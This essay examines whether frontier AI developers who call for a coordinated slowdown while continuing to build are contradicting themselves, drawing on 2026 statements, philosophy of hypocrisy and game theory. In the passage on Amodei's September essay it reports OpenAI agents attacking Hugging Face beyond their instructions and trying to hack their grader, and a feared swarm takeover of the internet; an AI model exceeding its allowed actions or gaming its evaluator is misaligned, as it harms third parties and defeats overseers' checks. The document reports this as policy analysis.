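# Calling for an AI slowdown while building frontier AI: is the position consistent?

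## What are AI developers asking for when they call for a slowdown?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies are called frontier developers. In 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that AI progress should slow down, while their companies kept building more capable models. Whether that makes sense depends a lot on what they were asking for.

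A "slowdown" is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress. People calling for one have asked for a six-month halt in training and for a slower rate of improvement. Most often, at least in 2026, they have asked for the tools that would make a slowdown possible later.

### From the 2023 letter to Davos

The public argument goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 for at least six months. This is a pause in the strict sense, meaning a halt in training more capable models for a set time or until some condition holds. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to stop all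 AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including AI experts and industry executives, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written a year later. Elon Musk was among the signatories. No pause followed. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies and that their executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

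The request went to all laboratories at once, so an executive could sign it without saying what his company would do if the others carried on. Developers have mostly not said this in their later statements either.

By January 2026 the heads of two frontier developers were also saying, in milder words, that they would like things to go slower. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Amodei thought that AI better than humans at everything might be one or two years away, maybe a little more. Hassabis gave five to ten years for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He said that a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good, so that society could get this right, but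 that it would require some coordination. Amodei said that he preferred Hassabis's timelines to his own.

Amodei himself raised the question of why they don't slow down, and Minton Beddoes told him, "you could just slow down". He said they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted Washington to change its policy and stop the sale of advanced chips to China. Without those sales, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out.

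Minton Beddoes was proposing unilateral restraint, in which a developer slows or stops without waiting for others to do the same. Amodei replied by describing the difficulties of coordinated restraint, in which several developers or states slow down under a shared agreement or law. A developer may also offer conditional restraint, agreeing to slow or stop only if others do, or to continue holding back only if others follow. A company can make such an offer immediately, without a treaty. The conditions deserve close reading because the offer requires almost nothing of the company until someone accepts it.

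Hassabis came close to such an offer on another Davos panel. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said, "I think so." He was saying only what he would advocate, and the condition was very demanding. He did not say what Google DeepMind would do if, for instance, every American company agreed and one Chinese company did not.

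At the end of the interview, Minton Beddoes suggested to Hassabis and Amodei that everyone should perhaps hope for the slower timeline. One of them replied that he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, and she answered that they could do something about it. The Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, attributes the preference to Hassabis, while Transformer attributes it to Amodei. The discrepancy matters little because both men had already said something similar.

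The same week, Hassabis said in an interview that it might be a good thing that AI was not moving faster (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was discussing a retreat from open research and shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory. Nobody chose these constraints to make AI safer, so they are not a deliberate slowdown, and a developer can welcome them without giving anything up.

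### Asking for the option

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is a much fuller statement, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. In full recursive self-improvement, they do this without human involvement. Favaro and Clark said Anthropic had not reached that point yet and that reaching it was not inevitable. But they reported that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. They also worried that today's rare faults in model behaviour might compound as models built their successors, until people lost control of the models.

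Favaro and Clark thought that an effective slowdown, if one were possible, would likely be a good thing, but they asked for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which does not exist yet. They said that creating it would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. The parties would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They would also need a way to verify that the others had slowed down. Favaro and Clark noted that verification is hard because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead.

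Favaro and Clark wanted to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, rather than appeal to a single government or company. They promised that Anthropic would do research, publish results from those conversations, and help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. If such systems existed, they wrote of Anthropic, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

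This is conditional restraint, which requires first that the means of checking exist and then that rivals stop. In June 2026 the means did not exist, so the pledge did not require Anthropic to slow down that month. The word "expect" also makes the pledge a forecast of Anthropic's own conduct, which is weaker than a promise. Still, this was more than Hassabis or Amodei had offered at Davos, because Anthropic was now describing its own conduct as well as its preferences. Favaro and Clark wrote that one laboratory could stop alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, since it would change which laboratory was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

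By late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter requesting the option to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories made a single request, that the US government support international work on the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

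Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use, as thezvi stressed, and did not ask anyone to begin slowing down. This meant people could sign without a settled view on whether a slowdown was necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

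Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company said in its endorsement that it would slow down in the meantime. Only a small share of employees signed. Andrew Trask, in a tally that thezvi reproduced, used LinkedIn headcounts to put the share at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who are in a position to know how fast the work is going.

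### From an option to a demand

On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, which none of that year's earlier statements had done. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Two developments had convinced him. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, going after targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the "grader" responsible for evaluating them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

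He wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the question was always what one would do with the extra time. He thought the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (roughly, whether they do what people intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that even an extra year or two before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One can dispute his judgement about 2023, but his change of mind is consistent, because he asked the same question both times and the models had changed.

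He added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would keep building but take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The "we" in "we must slow" includes Anthropic itself, as the plan that follows makes clear. Anthropic committed unilaterally and immediately to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access inside a company similar to that of its employees. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

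Anthropic cannot carry out the rest of the plan alone, including the limits on the rate of progress. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, which might require a US antitrust exemption. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that capped nuclear missiles and judged just at the edge of what is possible. He also floated a worldwide pause, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, but called such an agreement unlikely. In the meantime, he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

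Infobae argued that the only step Anthropic is taking on its own is to let outsiders observe it, and that it will keep training at the pace of the race until the rest of the industry, Washington and geopolitical rivals act. This correctly describes what Amodei committed his company to, but perhaps understates the value of the evaluators. In June Anthropic had made its own slowdown conditional on verification, and giving outsiders broad access provides some of that verification, at least at one company. A developer that wanted to make a later agreement possible would have reason to start with such access, but so would one that wanted good publicity without giving up much, and the promise alone doesn't show which motive is at work.

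### How other company heads replied

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within days. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He added that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He thus matched the one thing Anthropic had promised to do on its own, but on the rest he committed to no more than Amodei had.

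Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his later remark that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. This differs substantially from Amodei's proposal, because pacing concerns how fast capabilities grow. If companies only hold back releases, capabilities can grow inside the laboratory as fast as before. Withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from what thezvi described as an internal OpenAI model. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly reported that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

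Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also voiced support. The governments whose help Amodei needed were less receptive than his competitors. Alberto reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Outside the industry, Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to the person proposing the remedy. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

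### Slower, but no pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay that also outlines possible legislation, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In the same passage, he wrote that developers must "slow down enough" to get through a dangerous period.

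The combination is coherent if pacing is different from pausing. It is harder to reconcile with what Amodei's own company, Anthropic, published in June, when Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected that Anthropic would join one. Perhaps Amodei was thinking in November only of a pause by Anthropic, or by the United States, with China carrying on. His remark about authoritarian states suggests this, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, read him that way. But the benefits of AI, and the belief that one can build it safely, would also count against an indefinite pause that everyone joined. Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say outright whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. The request is fair, because someone who would refuse even that pause wants much less than someone who worries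 only about being the one company to stop.

Amodei made one promise in November that does not depend on rivals. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic itself judges when that condition holds, however, and thezvi complained that Amodei never explained how the company would find out that it was wrong. Amodei believed that safe development was possible but that the industry was going too fast. In these statements, he, Altman and Hassabis asked for the means to slow down together, but none of them promised to improve models more slowly in that situation while competitors kept up their speed.

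Critics had raised this as early as June. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied to *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic warns of the end of humanity and then races ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that the company wanted people to discuss an option it had no plan to take. Outlook Business reported both remarks. Sacks and Marcus were accusing Anthropic of insincerity. But even if the head of a frontier developer sincerely believes that everyone should slow down, there is still the question of whether he can consistently keep building.

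## Is it a contradiction to ask everyone to slow down while building faster?

Critics often say that the developers contradict themselves. In June, Potarazu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to hit the brakes while stepping on the accelerator* that it sounds contradictory to critics when Anthropic warns that the world might need a pause while raising enormous amounts of capital and competing fiercely for market leadership. He expected supporters to reply that a company can believe in a technology's potential and also recognise its dangers. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection that the company seems to act on its belief in the potential and only talk about the dangers.

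People who call this a contradiction may be making any of four accusations, and each needs its own evidence. To show a logical contradiction, a critic has to find two statements by the developer that cannot both be true. To show that the developer is acting against its own principle, the critic has to identify the principle and how the developer is breaking it now. To show hypocrisy, the critic has to show that the developer claims a moral position that its own conduct undermines. Failing to do as it says is not enough, because people who change their minds or give in to temptation do that too. To show insincerity, the critic needs evidence of what the people in charge believe. An internal document might prove it, or a refusal to join a slowdown on the terms they had proposed.

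Any of these can be true without the others. A lobbyist can make a consistent case for a slowdown while privately thinking it is pointless, and a chief executive can sincerely call for one and still be a hypocrite.

### From "all of us" to "me"

Building a model is not a statement, so strictly speaking it cannot contradict one. The critic has to take the developer to be claiming, by its conduct, that it may carry on. The accusation then depends on this inference:

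1. All frontier developers should slow down.
2. Therefore this developer should slow down, whatever the others do.

Claim (2) does not follow from (1), because (2) also covers situations in which the other developers have carried on, and (1) does not. The inference can seem valid because "all" includes this developer, so if the best outcome is one in which everyone slows down, this developer slows down in that outcome too.

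Philosophers who study the logic of obligation write O(p) for "p ought to be the case" and O(p | q) for "p ought to be the case, given q". Let A mean that this developer slows down and R mean that its rivals do. The developer has called for O(A and R), which means that everyone ought to slow down. The critic needs O(A | not-R), which means that the developer ought to slow down given that its rivals don't. The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose someone thinks it would be best if everyone slowed down, worse if everyone carried on, and worst of all if the most careful developer stopped while the rest carried on. This person accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Their ranking may be wrong, but it is consistent.

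For example, someone in Britain might believe that the whole country should switch to driving on the right, but it would be dangerous for her to switch on her own.

A critic could answer that "we should all" often does mean each of us should, regardless of what others do, as "we should all stop lying" normally does. That reading depends on whether one person's restraint does any good by itself. Favaro and Clark's view that a lone stop would accomplish much less implies that stopping alone is worse than stopping together, but not that it is worse than carrying on. To justify carrying on, a developer has to add that stopping alone would make things worse, or would do too little good to outweigh its drawbacks. Amodei's "we must slow" sounds unconditional, but read together with the plan that follows it, it does not commit him to (2), so the charge of logical contradiction fails. Judging whether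 the ranking behind the plan is right requires game theory and evidence about rivals.

### Does your duty depend on what people will actually do?

The developers' defence relies on a prediction that others will not slow down. Some philosophers are suspicious of predictions like this. The classic discussion is Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Their best-known example is Professor Procrastinate, which Chung's *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019) sets out clearly. The professor is invited to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. Should he accept?

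Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism, according to which an option should be judged by what would actually happen if the agent took it. On that view, he should decline. Under the rival view, possibilism, an option should be judged by the best outcome it could have, so he should accept, because he can accept and then write. The philosopher Jennie Louise applies the same distinction to someone considering whether to commit herself to a life of sacrifice. The best possible outcome of that commitment may be very different from what would actually happen if she made it.

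Actualism seems to lead to a contradiction of its own, because it implies that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write, and he cannot do both. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer, which is that he ought to say no only because he would not write. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to have said no. So he could still do everything he ought to do.

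The developers' obligations have the same structure. They ought to slow down together, but if the ranking above is right, each ought to carry on while the others do. If they all slowed down, the obligation to carry on would disappear.

The developers' case differs from Procrastinate's in a way that at first favours them, because he is predicting his own failure and they are predicting what their rivals will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the debate as one about how an agent's own free actions bear on her obligations. A possibilist tells Procrastinate to accept because he is able to write the review, but Anthropic has no such power over OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory. So it seems that even a possibilist can treat rivals' conduct as given, as long as Anthropic's own choices wouldn't change it. If one developer's pause would lead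 others to pause, an actualist would have to count that in favour of pausing.

A developer is in Procrastinate's position when it predicts its own behaviour. If a company says it could not keep up a pause because its investors would soon make it resume, it is using its own weakness as an excuse, which a possibilist would not accept.

The same goes for the industry as a whole. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk can each fairly say that he does not control the others. But if each carries on because he expects the others to, together they make that expectation true. As a group, they can blame somebody else only by pointing to China or to Meta.

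Jackson and Pargetter also distinguished judging options from choosing which options to compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as writing that this choice "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". To decide what the industry should do, we compare a joint slowdown with a race, but to decide what one developer should do, we compare the things it can do by itself. These include stopping, training models only good enough to keep level with its rivals, and waiting before training one that would put it ahead. Even if stopping alone is worse than racing, going as fast as possible may not be the best option left. So a prediction about rivals might justify staying near the frontier without justifying pushing it forward.

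### The rich egalitarian and the willing taxpayer

A critic can accept all this and still say that the developers do not live by their own principles. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen put a similar question to rich people who believe in economic equality, and discussed their excuses for keeping their money. They say that private giving makes little difference, that justice is for the state to enforce, that philanthropy cannot remove the deeper inequality of power, or that so much private effort would be an unreasonable psychological burden.

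Frontier developers have given some very similar excuses. Favaro and Clark's remark that one laboratory could accomplish little is a version of the "drop in the ocean" excuse. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to the US government, as the egalitarian turns to the state.

But the first excuse is stronger when it comes from a developer. If a rich egalitarian gives a poor family £1,000, the family is £1,000 better off whether or not anyone else gives. The benefit of a developer's pause may depend much more on what others do. If rivals would reach the same capabilities a few weeks later, the pause delays those capabilities by only a few weeks.

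*If You're an Egalitarian … so What?* (2022) takes up the objection that Cohen asks too much of egalitarians. MacLeod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, argues that we need a nuanced view of what adequate fidelity to one's political principles requires. That seems a good question to ask about a developer. If its principle is that everyone should slow down together, being faithful to it may not require stopping alone. But it surely requires something, such as helping to build the means of verification and not lobbying against the rules the developer says it wants. A developer that did neither would be acting against its own principle, even if it was right not to stop alone.

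A rich person who campaigns for a higher top rate of tax while paying only what she owes is a more favourable comparison for the developers. Most people would not call her inconsistent, because she supports a rule that would collect from everybody, and a voluntary payment from her would not replace that rule. Voting against the tax, or moving her money abroad once it passed, would show that she was not serious. A developer that asks for binding limits and keeps building until they arrive is in much the same position, except that no parliament has authority over every frontier developer in the way that one has authority over a country's taxpayers.

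Both comparisons miss what is most worrying about the developers' conduct. The rich person who pays only what she owes is failing to help, and an egalitarian who thinks her wealth rightfully belongs to others would judge her more harshly. But keeping her money does not make poverty worse each year or make it harder for her neighbours to be generous. A frontier developer that trains a more capable model adds to the danger it is warning about and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The competitive pressure that the employees' letter described therefore comes partly from their own employers, even though each developer uses its rivals' refusal to slow down as an excuse.

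A factory owner who campaigns for limits on pollution while pouring waste into the river is a closer match, especially if her low costs make it harder for cleaner competitors to survive. She isn't contradicting herself, and she may be sincere. But the people downstream still have a complaint against her, and it would be just as strong if she had never campaigned. Her consistency doesn't settle how strong that complaint is if others would have polluted the river just as much, which is a question about complicity.

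### Hypocrisy and the right to blame

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), philosophers have understood hypocrisy in two main ways. The older view is that hypocrites pretend to hold principles they don't, to mislead or manipulate others. The other is that they make exceptions of themselves.

The first view fits the developers badly unless they are lying about their beliefs, because they build their models openly. On the second view, the answer depends on the proposal. In June, Anthropic asked for a pause that would apply to itself and its rivals on the same terms, so it made no exception for itself. Amodei's wish to stop sales of advanced chips to China is harder to defend, because it would slow Chinese developers but not American ones. If his fear of authoritarian states building AI first is a good reason to treat them differently, he isn't making an arbitrary exception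 for his own side. But someone in Beijing could fairly reply that everyone who asks for an exception has a reason like this.

Isserow and Klein (2017) give a third account in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*. They say that hypocrites are people who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgments and their actions. By moral authority they mean a standing within a community that lets a person condemn others and be taken seriously. The mismatch alone is not enough, because someone who changed her views after careful thought has not undermined her moral authority, and neither Isserow and Klein nor most other people would call her a hypocrite. In their clearest cases, a trusted person blames others for something and then does it himself, like an animal-rights campaigner who secretly eats bacon. They also apply the idea to organisations, and note that people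 already accuse large corporations of hypocrisy about the environment.

It matters a lot whether a developer is proposing a rule or blaming its rivals. Isserow and Klein discuss what they call "disowning prefaces", such as "I'm not in a position to criticise him, but…". A speaker who begins like this gives up some authority and so has less to lose. A chief executive who says "we are all in this race, ourselves included, and we need help to get out of it" does something similar. He has more authority to lose if he presents his own company as the responsible one and scolds the others for their speed. This risk is greater for Anthropic than for xAI, because Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity.

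The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that hypocritical blame violates the equal standing of persons. We all have an interest in avoiding blame, and a hypocrite who blames others for what he does himself treats his own interest as more important than theirs. On this view, a developer loses its standing to blame a rival for racing when it excuses itself for the same thing. It could keep that standing by accepting as much blame as it gives.

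Isserow and Klein think Wallace's account is insightful but too narrow. It deals only with criticism, and they point out that a secret libertine who praises chastity is as much a hypocrite as one who condemns the unchaste. They also doubt that a theory built on feelings such as blame can cover companies and countries, which may not have feelings. The first objection matters here because developers mostly make recommendations and rarely condemn anyone. If Isserow and Klein are right, avoiding condemnation is not enough to clear a developer of hypocrisy.

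Even a proven hypocrite may give good advice. Isserow and Klein imagine a friend with a wardrobe full of fur coats who criticises someone for buying mink. She may be right about fur, and for the right reasons. Concluding that she must be wrong because she owns furs is a fallacy known as *tu quoque* ("you too"). Likewise, if AI is advancing too fast to be safe, that is true whatever Anthropic or OpenAI does next. If the developers were hypocrites, they would lose the right to blame others, but other people could still check their arguments.

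The speaker's conduct can still be indirect evidence. Isserow and Klein allow that when someone fails to meet her own standard, we may reasonably suspect that she does not take it very seriously or that it is too demanding for anyone. Outsiders might likewise suspect that developers who keep building think the danger is smaller than they say, or that stopping alone is harder than their critics suppose. But a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together would also keep building for now if it thought stopping alone was pointless, so its continued building does little to show which explanation is right.

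That is also why insincerity is so hard to prove from the fact that Anthropic keeps building. Sacks and Marcus inferred insincerity in June from the gap between Anthropic's words and its plans. The inference would be much stronger if other developers verifiably stopped and Anthropic found a reason not to. Commercial motives give some grounds for suspicion, but a company can profit from a rule it honestly believes in.

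### Do people listen to someone who does not do it himself?

People may ignore advice from a hypocrite, even though the hypocrisy doesn't make the advice false. The best evidence is about climate change. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published a study of how people react to climate researchers who use a lot of energy themselves. Attari told Inside Climate News (*Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny*) that researchers had studied overweight doctors who give diet advice but had done nothing comparable for climate scientists.

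Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes an online survey of about 3,000 Americans. Participants read an invented story about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk advising the audience to fly less and use less energy at home. Versions of the story, assigned at random, differed in what they revealed about the speaker's own habits. In one, an audience member asks whether he flew across the country to be there, and he replies that he regularly flies to lectures all over the world. Participants objected more to a wasteful home than to flying. Buying carbon offsets helped the speaker's reputation but did not fully repair it.

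*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), a follow-up, reports the main figures. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with low home energy use averaged +0.55 in 2016 and the one with high use averaged 0.00. The share of participants who intended to save energy at home ranged from under 30% to nearly 90%, depending on how credible they found him. But participants who trusted the researcher may also have differed in other ways from those who did not, so we cannot attribute the whole range to his home energy use.

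For the 2019 paper, Attari and colleagues recruited 3,646 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This time the researcher in the story also recommended one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Then someone asked about his home, which was a modest house with efficient appliances in half the stories and a large house with a high energy bill in the other half. His average credibility was +0.51 with the modest house and +0.07 with the large one. Support for the policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most policies. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six, it fell by only 0.07 points, not a statistically significant change.

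Credibility fell from +0.51 to +0.07, or 22% of its scale, while policy support fell by 0.2 points, or 5% of the distance from strong opposition to strong support. Part of the fall in credibility is built into the measure. For one of the six items on the credibility scale, people judge whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and those who have just read about his enormous house tend to say no. The fall in policy support doesn't have this problem, so it is probably the better guide to how much a speaker's conduct weakens his case for a new law.

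A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that lost credibility can be regained. Attari and colleagues told 1,772 participants about a researcher who had kept, partly changed or completely changed his wasteful habits. Even partial change restored his credibility to about the level of someone with a low footprint. In the version about his home, partial change meant fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat.

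The paper cautions that it measured only what people said they would do, and that how long the effects last is unknown. The sample for the policy experiment was also more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole.

More recent work suggests that people can find a speaker both hypocritical and persuasive. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans profiles of two climate scientists, one of whom also went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than a scientist who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. In a second study, 636 participants also rated a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience as less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research. These experiments were about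 activism rather than energy use. Oddly, participants rated scientists as more hypocritical for acting on their views, perhaps because an accusation of hypocrisy sometimes expresses a general dislike of being preached at.

These experiments all tested opinions of climate scientists, not AI developers, and the comparison could mislead in either direction. Attari's researcher told his audience to use less energy at home, which he could easily have done himself. A developer that asks for coordinated restraint cannot achieve it alone, so listeners might forgive it more readily. But they might also judge it more harshly, because one professor's home energy use has almost no effect on the climate, whereas a frontier developer is one of a handful of companies creating the danger it describes, and it earns money by doing so. The result about partial reform may be the most useful one for developers.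 If it carries over to AI, a developer might regain a good deal of trust by visibly slowing down in some limited way, even if it never stopped.

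## When does it make sense to keep racing while wanting everyone to slow down?

The developers' defence depends on how they rank slowing down together, slowing down alone and racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps identify which rankings justify racing.

Suppose there are only two developers, equally strong, and each chooses to slow down or to race without knowing what the other will do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the developer's own lights. Each developer has four payoffs to consider:

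| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer slows** | *a* | *b* |
| **This developer races** | *c* | *d* |

A developer that says everyone should slow down is telling us only that *a* is greater than *d*. The case for racing depends on *b* and *c*.

People often argue about different boxes of this table without noticing. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a pause that would bind both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter is talking about *a* and the opponent about *b*. The opponent misreads the proposal, but *b* still matters because it affects what a developer should do before any agreement exists.

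### Three games with different answers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. Suppose that if its rival slows, a lab gets a payoff of 5 from racing and 4 from slowing, and that if its rival races, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from slowing. Racing is better either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 4 by slowing.

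Asking for a binding rule is just as rational. Suppose a government fines any developer that races, and the fine lowers its payoff by 3. Then *c* falls to 2 and *d* to −1, so slowing is better whatever the rival does. Both slow, both get 4, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would work. A developer therefore has good reason to lobby for the fine and to race until it arrives. But it would also break a voluntary agreement if it could get away with it, because racing while its rival slows gets it 5 instead of 4. Without enforcement, its rival has little reason to trust its promise to slow down if the rival does.

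Now change one number. Let *c* = 3, perhaps because the developer is afraid of what its own rushed model might do even if it wins. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. In general, the developer should slow when

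*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

Here *d* − *b* is what it loses by slowing when the rival races, and *a* − *c* is what it loses by racing when the rival slows.

In this game, a developer that thinks its rival has an even chance of slowing down is right to race, and can sincerely wish that both would stop. But the rival is making the same calculation about the developer, so each has a strong reason to make the other more confident that it will slow down. A promise to slow down if the other does is also more believable here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the developer would want to keep it.

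Finally, let *a* = 4, *b* = 2.5, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. Slowing gives the developer 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 2.5 rather than 2 if the rival races. The formula gives a threshold of −1, so slowing is better however unlikely the rival is to slow. A developer with these payoffs may still want a binding rule, since it gets 4 rather than 2.5 when the rival also slows, but it should slow down while it waits. It cannot use its rival's racing to justify its own, because it would do better to slow even if the rival kept racing.

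Altman seems to put at least the worst kinds of haste in this category. In September he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He also said that pacing has significant drawbacks but would be worth it. If he meant the line about recklessness literally, there is some speed at which OpenAI should slow down whatever anyone else does, though he did not say what it is.

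Some people think *d* is greater than *a*, meaning that a race is better than a joint slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view but sets out the reasons its supporters would give. One is that AI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so slowing down would delay those benefits. Another is that researchers may need more capable models to learn how to make such models safe, so slowing development would also slow safety research. A developer that believes this can consistently race and oppose a slowdown, but it would be insincere if it called for one.

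### Hobbes and Rawls on going first

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the danger of going first. In chapter 14 he considers two people who make a covenant that neither will carry out immediately. If no power can enforce it, he writes, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because he has no assurance that the other will follow. In chapter 15 he adds that someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others. For Hobbes, the laws of nature are rules of reason that tell us to seek peace. They always oblige us to want people to follow them, but oblige us to act on them only when we have enough security.

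That is very close to what the developers say. But Hobbes also limits the excuse. He says that anyone who has sufficient security that others will follow the rules, but doesn't follow them himself, is seeking war. He describes a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever it benefits him, and replies that nobody would knowingly accept such a person as an ally. He also says a fear can void a covenant only if it comes from something that happened after the parties made it. So a developer that signed a slowdown agreement could not later use the secrecy of Chinese laboratories as a reason to leave, since it knew about that secrecy when it signed.

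The comparison with Hobbes also makes the developers' case look a little stronger than it is. In his state of nature, the first person to disarm may be killed, whereas a company that slows down first may lose customers, investors and influence over how AI turns out. Those losses are serious but may not ruin the company. For a country that fears military defeat, *b* may be much closer to what Hobbes had in mind.

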